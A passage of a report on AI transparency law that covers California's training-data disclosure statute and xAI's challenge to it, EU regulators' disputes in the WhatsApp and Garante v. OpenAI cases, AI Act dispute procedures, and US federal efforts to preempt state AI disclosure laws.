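California's AB 2013 is a harder case, because a list of datasets looks more like a product description than an opinion. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it also covers free systems and systems released as far back as 2022. It has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

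The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns the datasets or where they came from, how many data points they contain (a rough range is enough), whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called AB 2013 "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes it. The company argued that its datasets are valuable because rivals do not know what is in them, and that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation. It also said that the law compelled it to speak and was too vague to follow.

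Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend AB 2013 for xAI while the case continued. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) includes extracts from his ruling on the free speech claim. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, for example by showing whether a model's training data included medical information. He thought the law might well pass the *Zauderer* test, but he used intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

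xAI had questioned whether the summaries were of any value to consumers. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he left open whether evidence might later show that the summaries were of little use, or that the law demanded more than its aim required. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* (2026) likewise stresses that the ruling did not declare the law constitutional.

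On vagueness, Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was not very clear on its own, but reasoned that the twelve topics listed after it made up for that, even though the list is not exhaustive. Lawmakers who add a minimum list to an open phrase therefore make the duty easier to defend against a vagueness claim. They may also expose it to other challenges, because a company can call each extra item a trade secret or an unnecessary burden.

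The trade secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Bernal complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Describing its secrets in a public document could have destroyed them, but US courts can accept confidential evidence under seal, much as Dun & Bradstreet could show its formula to a judge without showing it to CK.

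### The appeal, and what California says the law requires

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must keep complying with the law in the meantime. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, and argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show competitors what data to collect.

California replies that AB 2013 requires only factual, high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not named a single trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state and asks the court to apply a relaxed test to disclosures of accurate information about commercial products. In another brief, AI researchers warned that undisclosed training data can hide an overlap with the questions used to test a model,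 according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

If California persuades the court that AB 2013 asks for little, it may keep the law but weaken it, because companies can quote that argument when the state complains that a summary is too thin. The summaries published so far are very general. Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and that xAI's disclosure also names only broad groups.

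At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest raised the opposite worry, asking the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The list of topics is not exhaustive, so xAI can say it fears future demands more than the current one. The court can decide an injunction case without saying how detailed a summary must be. AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own, so California would probably have to bring a separate case under its unfair competition law to test whether a particular summary is adequate.

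### A climate ruling that could affect safety reports

Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court distinguished three kinds of disclosure.

The duty to disclose a company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys, passed intermediate scrutiny. Investors can use these figures. Emissions by suppliers and customers concern other people's conduct, and the reporting company often has to estimate them, so the court applied strict scrutiny to the duty to disclose them. It found that this duty probably violated the First Amendment.

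The court also objected to the requirement to report on climate-related financial risk. To write these reports, companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court regarded this as forcing companies to express value judgements on a politically contested subject. California may not enforce these parts of the laws, but the ruling is preliminary and both sides can still present their full case (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

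The ruling helps California defend AB 2013 in one way, because facts about the datasets a developer used are closer to a company's own emissions than to a forecast. xAI could still argue that some required disclosures concern other people's property, such as whether a dataset contains copyrighted works, and that it would have to estimate the answer for data it obtained from suppliers.

The ruling could cause more trouble for the risk summaries that SB 53 requires. For the developer whose model helped novices with a pathogen, the test score is a fact about its own product, but saying whether the model might contribute to more than 50 deaths is a prediction. Explaining why that risk is acceptable involves a value judgement. A developer could argue that the prediction and the explanation resemble the climate-risk reports and should therefore face strict scrutiny.

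California could reasonably reply that SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and methods, so the state is not dictating how they must think about risk. The danger of someone making a pathogen is also less politically divisive than climate policy, and few state interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths. But the state would still have to show that publication was necessary and that an alternative, such as a confidential report, would not serve its purpose equally well.

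If courts extend the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling to AI, US law will favour disclosure of figures over disclosure of a company's reasons and forecasts. The EU judges in CK's case, by contrast, wanted the company to explain its reasoning and thought a formula was not enough. A reader judging whether a model is safe needs both figures and reasoning, because a pathogen score means little without knowing why the developer thought it low enough.

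### Why courts have said little about system cards

By early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a system card or model card disclosed enough. CK, the drivers and Loomis all asked about a decision that had already affected them. A pathogen test produces no decision about anyone, so the GDPR gives members of the public no similar right to demand the result. A job applicant rejected by an automated hiring tool might be able to get an explanation of that decision, but not the safety tests of the model inside the tool.

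Some cases concern what a company tells the public, such as the litigation over WhatsApp's privacy notices and California's suit against OpenAI. In the California suit, a court could decide whether OpenAI's assurances about its test security were misleading. How much a system card must contain is a separate question, since a card can be accurate and still omit most of what matters.

SB 53 involves courts more directly, because the attorney general can sue over a missing report. Even then, the judgment might come too late for the people using the model. Developers often replace their leading models in less than eleven months, which is how long the case over AB 2013 had lasted by the end of November without a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

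A late ruling can still change future disclosures. CK's case began with one contract, but the Court of Justice's reading of "meaningful" applies throughout the EU to companies that make automated decisions about people. A ruling on one system card could similarly show every developer how much detail a judge expects.

Such a ruling would be harder to work out than the one in CK's case, where the Court of Justice could start from what she needed to contest the refusal. Readers of an SB 53 disclosure have no decision to contest, and the law gives them no right to sue. A judge deciding whether one sentence about the pathogen test was enough would first have to decide what it was meant to let readers do.

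## How European authorities settle disagreements about transparency

Regulators usually examine a company's disclosures before any judge does. If the company operates across Europe, several regulators may read the same text and disagree about whether it gives people enough information. The GDPR has a procedure for settling these disagreements, and data protection authorities used all of it in a case against WhatsApp. The AI Act has its own procedure, but it covers fewer kinds of dispute.

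### Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp

Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main base. WhatsApp's lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In December 2018, after receiving complaints from users and non-users and a request for help from Germany, the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp told people enough about what it did with their data.

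Non-users were affected because WhatsApp could collect phone numbers from a user's contacts, including those of people who had never installed the app.

The Irish authority found that WhatsApp had failed to give users 41% of the information it owed them and had given non-users none, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021). It also found that piecing together what the company did disclose was "a needlessly frustrating exercise" that meant repeatedly searching the privacy policy and related pages. The authority proposed a fine of between 30 and 50 million euros, according to Erdem & Erdem's *Newsletter-2021* (2021).

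### What the other authorities objected to

Ireland sent its draft to the other authorities on 24 December 2020. Eight objected: two German authorities and those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. The Journal (2021) reported that the overwhelming majority of Ireland's findings went uncontested. The objectors mainly thought that Ireland had missed some breaches and proposed too small a fine.

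One disagreement was about whether WhatsApp had adequately explained why it used people's data. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" in doing so, but the company must tell people what that interest is. WhatsApp had listed its interests in bullet points under headings such as "For providing measurement, analytics, and other business services". Ireland's investigator had found a breach, but the Irish decision-maker thought the list gave users a "meaningful overview".

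Germany's federal authority objected that readers could not tell who WhatsApp's "other partners" were. Poland's authority considered the descriptions too unspecific. Italy's authority added that the section about children used the same vocabulary and style as the rest.

In April 2021, Ireland suggested compromises. Italy withdrew one objection, but no compromise satisfied all the authorities. Ireland decided not to follow any of the remaining objections. On 3 June, it referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities.

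### What the Board changed

The Board adopted its decision on 28 July 2021. It ordered Ireland to change the draft in several ways:

| Point in dispute | Irish draft | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's description of its legitimate interests | Sufficient | A breach |
| Explaining what happens if a user withholds data | A recommendation to improve the text | A breach |
| Codes that WhatsApp made from non-users' phone numbers | Anonymous | Personal data when stored with users' numbers, so WhatsApp owed non-users information about them |
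| The GDPR's general principle of transparency | No finding | A breach |
| Time to comply | Six months | Three months |
| Fine | 30 to 50 million euros | A higher sum, for Ireland to set |

The European Data Protection Board judged WhatsApp's list of interests by whether people could use it to object to the company's use of their data. People who object have to give reasons related to their own situation, so they need to know which data the company uses for which interest. WhatsApp's bullet points did not include this information. The Court of Justice later reasoned similarly in CK's case, when it asked what she needed to know to contest the refusal of her phone contract.

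The finding on the general principle was more controversial. The French authority couldn't see which facts would support it beyond those the narrower breaches already covered, and asked whether a company could lawfully be fined twice for the same conduct. WhatsApp made the same argument. The Board replied that the principle is broader than the detailed duties, and that failures as serious as WhatsApp's could breach both. According to Conformally, this finding accounted for 90 million euros of the eventual fine, more than the entire fine Ireland had proposed.

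Germany's federal authority had calculated that the proposed fine came to at most 11 cents per affected person. The Board agreed that it was too low to deter a company of that size and told Ireland to take the whole corporate group's worldwide turnover into account, but did not name a figure. Ireland settled on 225 million euros, and the Data Protection Commission's *WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021) records that Ireland also reprimanded WhatsApp and ordered it to correct the problems.

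The Board did not accept every objection. Hungary and Italy argued that WhatsApp had broken the rules intentionally, but the Board found no objective evidence of that and kept Ireland's finding of negligence. It also refused to consider Poland's objection to the fine because Poland had given no arguments to support the objection.

### WhatsApp's challenge in the EU courts

WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision. In December 2022, the court refused to hear the case because the Board's decision was only an intermediate step, and said WhatsApp should challenge Ireland's final decision in an Irish court.

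The Court of Justice overturned that order on 10 February 2026 in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). Its press release on the judgment, *GDPR* (2026), gives two main reasons. The Board's decision was final on the points it covered and bound the national authorities. It also directly affected WhatsApp, because Ireland could not drop the breaches the Board had found.

The judgment concerns only WhatsApp's right to sue. The case went back to the General Court, which has to rule on the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the transparency rules. By then, more than seven years had passed since Ireland opened its investigation.

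WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the Board an "unelected authority" that the EU courts should be able to hold fully accountable, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). Other companies may now bring similar cases. The Irish authority had collected only €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed, according to Business Recorder's *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (2026), so a large fine for poor disclosure can remain unpaid for years.

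### Why the regulators could reach a decision

The authorities disagreed about the facts, the law and the fine, but they still produced one decision that bound them all. Having a lead authority helped because they were all arguing about the same draft. Without one, WhatsApp might have faced eight separate orders about its privacy policy.

The other authorities also had to justify their objections. The Board considers only "relevant and reasoned" objections, in which an authority must explain what should change in the draft and why leaving it unchanged would put people's rights at risk. One of the German authorities only supported the other's objection on legitimate interests, and the Board disregarded that support.

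Once the file is complete, the Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and its chair can add a second month for a complex case. If the members still can't agree, they have two more weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks any tie. In the WhatsApp case, the Board took 44 days. The investigation that came before the formal disagreement had no such deadline, and Ireland took two years to circulate a draft.

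Judicial review takes longer, but it means that a majority of regulators cannot have the last word on what the law requires.

The procedure only partly settles how much companies must disclose. The Board explained what was wrong with WhatsApp's text but did not write an adequate version. Other companies could learn that "other business services" is too vague, but they still had to decide how much detail would be enough.

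### How states can contest a measure under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, each country's market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale there, can act against a high-risk system in its own market. The Act does not assign these systems a lead authority, but it provides a way to contest what a national authority has done.

Suppose the Spanish authority finds that the instructions for a hiring tool leave out its known error rates for older applicants, and that the omission puts applicants' rights at risk. It orders the provider to correct the instructions, normally within 15 working days. Springlex's *Article 79* requires the authority to tell the Commission and the other member states if it thinks the problem extends beyond Spain. If the provider does not fix the problem, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the tool, and must notify the Commission and the other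 states if it does.

Under Article 81 of the EU AI Act, authorities in other states then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified. If Sweden's authority, for example, objects because it considers the instructions good enough, the Commission must consult the Spanish authority and the provider, evaluate the measure and decide within six months of Spain's notification. The Commission can also start this process itself if it thinks Spain has broken EU law. For AI practices that the Act bans outright, the time limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

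If the Commission sides with Spain, the other states must take appropriate measures against the tool in their own markets. If it sides with Sweden, Spain must withdraw its measure. If the Commission finds that Spain was right but that the provider had followed a defective harmonised standard, it must also start the procedure for formal objections to standards, according to ai-act-law.eu. That could change what every provider has to disclose.

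The duties on hiring tools start in December 2027, so the Commission will not have to decide a case like this before then.

In the WhatsApp case, eight authorities were able to object that Ireland had demanded too little. But the AI Act's procedure starts only after a state has taken a measure, so it mainly protects providers from a state that demands too much. If Spain had examined the instructions and accepted them, Sweden would have had no measure to contest.

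Sweden could still act against the tool in its own market, so a lenient authority can't delay enforcement across the EU the way a lead authority under the GDPR can. But providers may have to satisfy several authorities until the Commission decides.

The Commission makes that decision alone, without a vote by the national authorities. It can act quickly, but it helped design many of the rules it would be interpreting. A state that loses can go to the Court of Justice. Providers may be able to challenge the decision too, and the WhatsApp judgment could help them if they can show that national authorities had no choice but to follow the Commission's decision.

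### What the AI Act's advisory bodies can do

The AI Act also created three bodies that may comment on a dispute but cannot bind a company, a national authority or the Commission.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Board | One representative from each member state | Coordinate national authorities, and give the Commission and the states opinions and recommendations |
| Scientific panel | Independent experts chosen by the Commission | Advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, and send it formal alerts about dangerous ones |
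| Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society, academics, and bodies including CEN and CENELEC | Give opinions and technical advice when the AI Board or the Commission asks |

The AI Board has a similar name to the European Data Protection Board and also represents the member states, but it has much less power. If 26 of its 27 members thought a provider's instructions were too vague, they could say so in an opinion, but the remaining state could ignore it.

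The scientific panel has the most direct influence on disclosure. It can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work. The Commission may refuse these written requests, even though it selects the panel's experts.

The panel could ask for the transcripts behind a reassuring test score for the model that helped novices make a pathogen, but it could not order the developer to publish them. The Advisory Forum could recommend in general terms that developers publish more about such tests, but only if asked for its opinion.

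### Disputes that no procedure covers

The largest gap concerns general-purpose models, because the AI Office supervises their providers for the whole EU. Suppose the AI Office accepts a confidential report on the pathogen test, while the French authority believes the public needs a summary. France can ask the Commission to use its powers and raise the matter in the AI Board, but it cannot force a vote the way Ireland's critics did. If the Commission declines, France's main remedy is to sue it.

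National authorities also depend on the AI Office for information. An authority investigating a hiring tool may need to know how the tool's underlying model works. If it can't get this from the provider, the AI Office must, within 30 days, supply the information that the Office considers relevant. The two bodies can therefore disagree about how much the Office should share.

A data protection authority and the AI Office can also reach different conclusions about the same model, since the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. The photographer's website, for example, was too small for the developer's list of scraped domains. The AI Office could find that the developer had completed its training-data summary correctly, while a data protection authority could find that the developer still owed her information because her website contained personal data.

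Both authorities could be right, because they would be applying different laws. The developer would have to meet both duties, so in practice the stricter authority would decide how much she learned.

A direct contradiction is harder to resolve. For example, a data protection authority might order a developer to explain how a model handles personal data, while the AI Office thinks the explanation would help attackers. The European Data Protection Board can't settle this, because its decisions bind only data protection authorities, and the AI Board can only give advice. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority that a competition authority interpreting the GDPR must consult the data protection authorities and may not depart from what they have already decided. That duty to cooperate would probably apply by analogy to the AI Office, but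 it comes with no deadline and no rule for deciding who prevails if consultation fails.

The AI Act required states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. A state without a working market surveillance authority cannot restrict a hiring tool or object when another state restricts one. The Commission can also contest a state's measure, but it may not notice a problem that affects only job applicants in a country where nobody is checking.

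### Italy's case against OpenAI

A disagreement over which authority is in charge can prevent a ruling on whether a company disclosed enough, as happened when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took action against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

The case began with a bug on 20 March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later, the Garante issued an emergency order temporarily restricting OpenAI's use of Italians' data. In April it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI took nine steps, including publishing a notice telling users and non-users how it used their data for training and running an information campaign in the Italian media.

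The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out the authority's objections to OpenAI's earlier privacy policy. The policy was available only in English and hard to find, and people signing up could not read it before entering their data. It covered the data of people using the service, but gave neither users nor non-users any information about the use of personal data to train the models.

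OpenAI replied that the policy mentioned using data to improve and develop its services. The Garante thought few readers would take this to mean training a new kind of AI, since online companies routinely say they improve their services.

OpenAI also pointed to research papers, technical documents, articles and posts it had published since 2019, which described how it trained models on public internet data. The Garante accepted that some of this material was technically valuable but saw no reason why an ordinary person would look for it, especially someone who did not use ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, a developer could publish a detailed model card or system card for experts and still fail to inform the people whose data it used.

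The Garante cited the WhatsApp decision when it added a breach of the general principle of transparency. In November 2024, it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, about 1.58% of the company's 2023 turnover:

| Breach | Fine |
|---|---|
| Poor transparency, no documented legal basis for training before launch, and no age checks | 9,000,000 euros |
| Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | 5,680,000 euros |
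| Failure to notify the Garante of the data leak | 320,000 euros |

It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

By then, the Irish authority was OpenAI's lead authority. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. The Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its formal charges.

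The Garante tried to divide the case. It sent Ireland the issues it considered ongoing, such as whether ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and whether OpenAI's later legal basis for training was valid. It kept the breaches it considered complete before February 2024, including those on transparency. OpenAI argued that the whole case should have gone to Ireland.

On 18 March 2026, the Rome court (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) agreed with OpenAI and annulled the entire decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. The opinion says that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches. The Garante took this to mean that the rule covers only such breaches, but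 the judge thought "mainly" showed that it covers others too.

The judge also objected to the Garante's approach on practical grounds. Authorities would have to decide whether a breach was complete or ongoing before they knew which of them had the power to decide the case, and one case could be split between several of them.

That was enough to annul the fine, so the court did not consider OpenAI's other arguments. It therefore did not rule on whether the privacy policy was adequate or whether research papers could make up for its gaps. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed this point in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives the tally as one fine, with none surviving.

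The ruling gives companies from outside the EU a possible way to change regulators. A company under investigation in one country can open an office in another and have the case transferred, as long as it does so before the final decision and the office is a genuine and lasting base. OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to open such an office, since it had millions of European users. Under the alternative rule, though, a company could face parallel cases about one privacy policy in every country where people used its product.

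Italy's view could still prevail through the procedure used in the WhatsApp case. If the Irish authority took up the transparency findings, it would have to send its draft decision to the Garante, which could object and push for a vote. But the Garante can't make Ireland open an investigation, and it can't object until Ireland produces a draft.

The emergency order had a faster effect than the fine. By 28 April 2023, OpenAI had told the Garante that it had published a policy about training, linked to it where people could read it before signing up, and created a form for Europeans who objected to the use of their data.

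## What happens when US federal and state authorities disagree

When US federal and state authorities disagree about what an AI developer must disclose, the outcome usually depends on whether federal law preempts, or displaces, state law. They have no joint board that could settle the matter by vote, as Europe's data protection authorities could in their dispute over WhatsApp.

### What Congress, agencies and presidents can do

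The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state laws on any subject within its powers. It can expressly bar states from regulating something. Courts can also find that Congress displaced a state law by implication, for instance because a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve.

If Congress required developers to publish pathogen test scores within 30 days of release and a state required them within seven days, a developer could obey both laws by publishing within seven days. The state law would remain valid if Congress had set a minimum requirement that states may exceed, but not if it had barred states from requiring more.

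A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it. If these include making binding rules on a subject, those rules can displace, or preempt, state law. A policy statement, which explains how an agency intends to enforce existing law, has much less force. Sayyed (2026) notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that courts give limited weight to an agency's views on preemption, particularly if it announced them outside formal rulemaking. Courts also presume that federal law does not preempt state law in fields that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection.

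An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can direct agencies to sue a state or use powers they already have, but it cannot repeal a state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advises companies that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts.

### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. Congress had already declined to override state AI laws, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and assigns tasks to several agencies until Congress passes one.

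| Who | Task | Due | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January | Set up on 9 January; the department has since backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state AI laws, and tie some broadband money to them | 11 March | Missed the deadline; no list seems to have appeared |
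| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the ban on deceptive practices preempts state AI laws | 11 March | Proposed a statement in July; no final version seems to have appeared |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Does not appear to have opened it |
| White House advisers | Recommend a law to Congress | No date | Sent four pages in March |

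Under the order, Commerce's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The FCC must also consider a "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Under the order, states with laws on Commerce's list would also lose access to some of the remaining federal broadband funds, and agencies may make other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law. If a state took such a grant, its transparency law could stay on the books while developers had little reason to obey it.

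Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that Commerce and the FTC were both more than a month late. Commerce's delay holds up much of the rest, because the broadband penalty can't be applied until Commerce lists the laws it covers, and the FCC's deadline is counted from the day that list is published.

### The Justice Department goes to court

The Justice Department's first case challenged a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions on jobs, loans and housing. xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case later that month. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law also imposed disclosure and reporting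 duties, but the department did not object to them in its announcement.

No judge ruled on the argument. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that all three parties asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might change the law. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, weeks before the original was due to take effect. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but legislators were already considering one.

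In August the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

If the task force challenged California's SB 53, it could argue that the state is regulating the whole country's AI industry. The Institute for Law & AI expects the task force to rely on the dormant commerce clause, a principle that stops states from discriminating against or unduly burdening trade with other states. California could answer that SB 53 treats developers from every state alike and mostly requires a few documents a year.

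### The FCC's possible disclosure standard

A federal disclosure standard could change what developers publish more than either lawsuit could, but the FCC may not have the power to adopt one. Congress created the agency to regulate communications such as telephone lines and broadcasting. When its chair, Brendan Carr, suggested in September 2025 that it might block "heavy handed" state AI laws, experts doubted that it had the authority, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

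The FCC had asked for comments that month on whether state AI laws hinder the building of communications networks, and the replies arrived just after the president's order. According to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*, the states went through laws on AI-set rents, scams and automated decisions and argued that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks. Three advocacy groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC (2026), argued that Congress had never given the FCC jurisdiction over state AI rules.

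Carr has since said that the FCC will open the proceeding the order asks for. "We're open-minded on where that goes," he added, according to FedScoop. The order allows this, because it requires the FCC only to determine whether to adopt a standard.

If the FCC adopted a federal disclosure standard and courts upheld it, its effect would depend on which state laws counted as "conflicting." For example, the standard might require developers to publish only a model's name, uses and capability scores, while California's SB 53 also requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. Developers would still have to publish those summaries if the federal standard set only a minimum. If it also barred states from requiring more, the summaries would become voluntary, and a developer that found its model helped novices make a pathogen could omit that finding.

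### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC instead relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' outputs. It approved the statement for publication by two votes to none (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that consumers expect accuracy because AI companies have advertised, "explicitly and implicitly," that their systems aim for the best answer possible. A company therefore deceives consumers, it says, if it trains its model to pursue some other objective without telling them, even if it does so to obey state law.

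The FTC Act does not expressly displace state law, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* explains, so the FTC argues that the Act implicitly preempts a state requirement if obeying it means deceiving consumers. The agency's main example is Colorado's AI law, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) notes that the theory could reach even the narrower law replacing it.

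According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the statement does not treat errors caused by the technology's limits as deceptive in themselves, and the FTC does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. Sayyed objects that the FTC never explains how this exempt behaviour differs from deception. A user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what she asked for. A developer that quietly made its model vague about virology, including on questions that are legal to answer, might not know whether the FTC would consider that deceptive.

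### A hiring tool caught between Colorado and the FTC

Suppose a company sells employers in Colorado a tool that ranks applicants for accounting jobs, and advertises that it "finds the most qualified people". The company discovers that the tool ranks older applicants lower because it weights recent certificates heavily. As the FTC reads Colorado's revised law, the company could be liable if an employer's use of the tool leads to discrimination. The company reduces the weight on certificates without telling anyone.

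The FTC would apply its usual test for deception, which is whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It could say that the advertisement promised a ranking by qualifications alone, that the company had secretly added a second objective, and that employers would want to know. The company could not defend itself by pointing to Colorado's law. If it restored the old weight, it would avoid FTC action but risk enforcement in Colorado.

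The company's way out is to keep the change and disclose it. The proposed statement gives some idea of how much disclosure would be enough, and Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) identifies some of the gaps:

| What the company tells employers | Would it satisfy the FTC? |
|---|---|
| A clause in the terms of service | Probably not, because the FTC rejects disclosures "buried" there |
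| A notice at sign-up, followed by advertisements promising the most accurate ranking | Probably not, because the later advertisements would outweigh it |
| "Our rankings are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law" | Unclear |
| A notice beside every ranking that the tool gives less weight to recent certificates, to reduce differences between age groups | Probably |

Sayyed argues that disclosure defeats the FTC's own case for preemption, because a company that can satisfy Colorado by changing the tool and the FTC by disclosing the change can obey both laws. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to federal law because it pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. Sayyed replies that a burden of disclosure is not enough to displace a state law. The example supports him, since one sentence beside the ranking would be enough to disclose the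 change.

The company could also deny that it distorted anything. If recent certificates are weak predictors of who will be a good accountant, giving them less weight made the ranking more accurate. The FTC would need a definition of accuracy to answer this, and its statement does not include one.

It is also unclear what consumers expect. The FTC cites evidence that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. As Sayyed points out, this shows that people rely on the answers, but not that they expect accuracy to be the developer's only aim. They may well assume that developers also aim for answers that are safe, polite and legal. The FTC accepts in its statement that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once.

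Other critics want the FTC to drop the proposal. EPIC (2026) argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law. In a joint comment (EFF, 2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. They add that vague wording would let officials put informal pressure on developers.

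The theory threatens transparency laws much less than it threatens Colorado's law. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents, not to change a model's answers. A developer that explains its safeguards in a published framework already does some of what the FTC wants, though few customers will read the framework. The proposal would in effect add a federal disclosure duty, requiring notices to be "persistent and prominent". The FTC has not said how often a notice must appear or how technical it may be.

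Comments closed on 31 July. The FTC's final version is unlikely to differ much from the White House's position, because the Supreme Court has allowed the president to remove FTC commissioners, as the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports.

### The House draft and the next Congress

Congress could settle most of these arguments by preempting state law. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft bill that attempts to do so (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

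SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois would probably fall under that ban, because they regulate how developers assess and control their models. Colorado's law is harder to classify because it covers companies' use of AI to make decisions. The timing would matter most in Illinois. If the ban started in mid-2027, it would last until mid-2030 and block the first two years of the state's mandatory audits.

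A federal disclosure duty might still be an improvement for people in the other 47 states if it were as detailed as the state laws it replaced. Otherwise, developers would have one lighter set of duties instead of three, and states could do nothing about it for three years.

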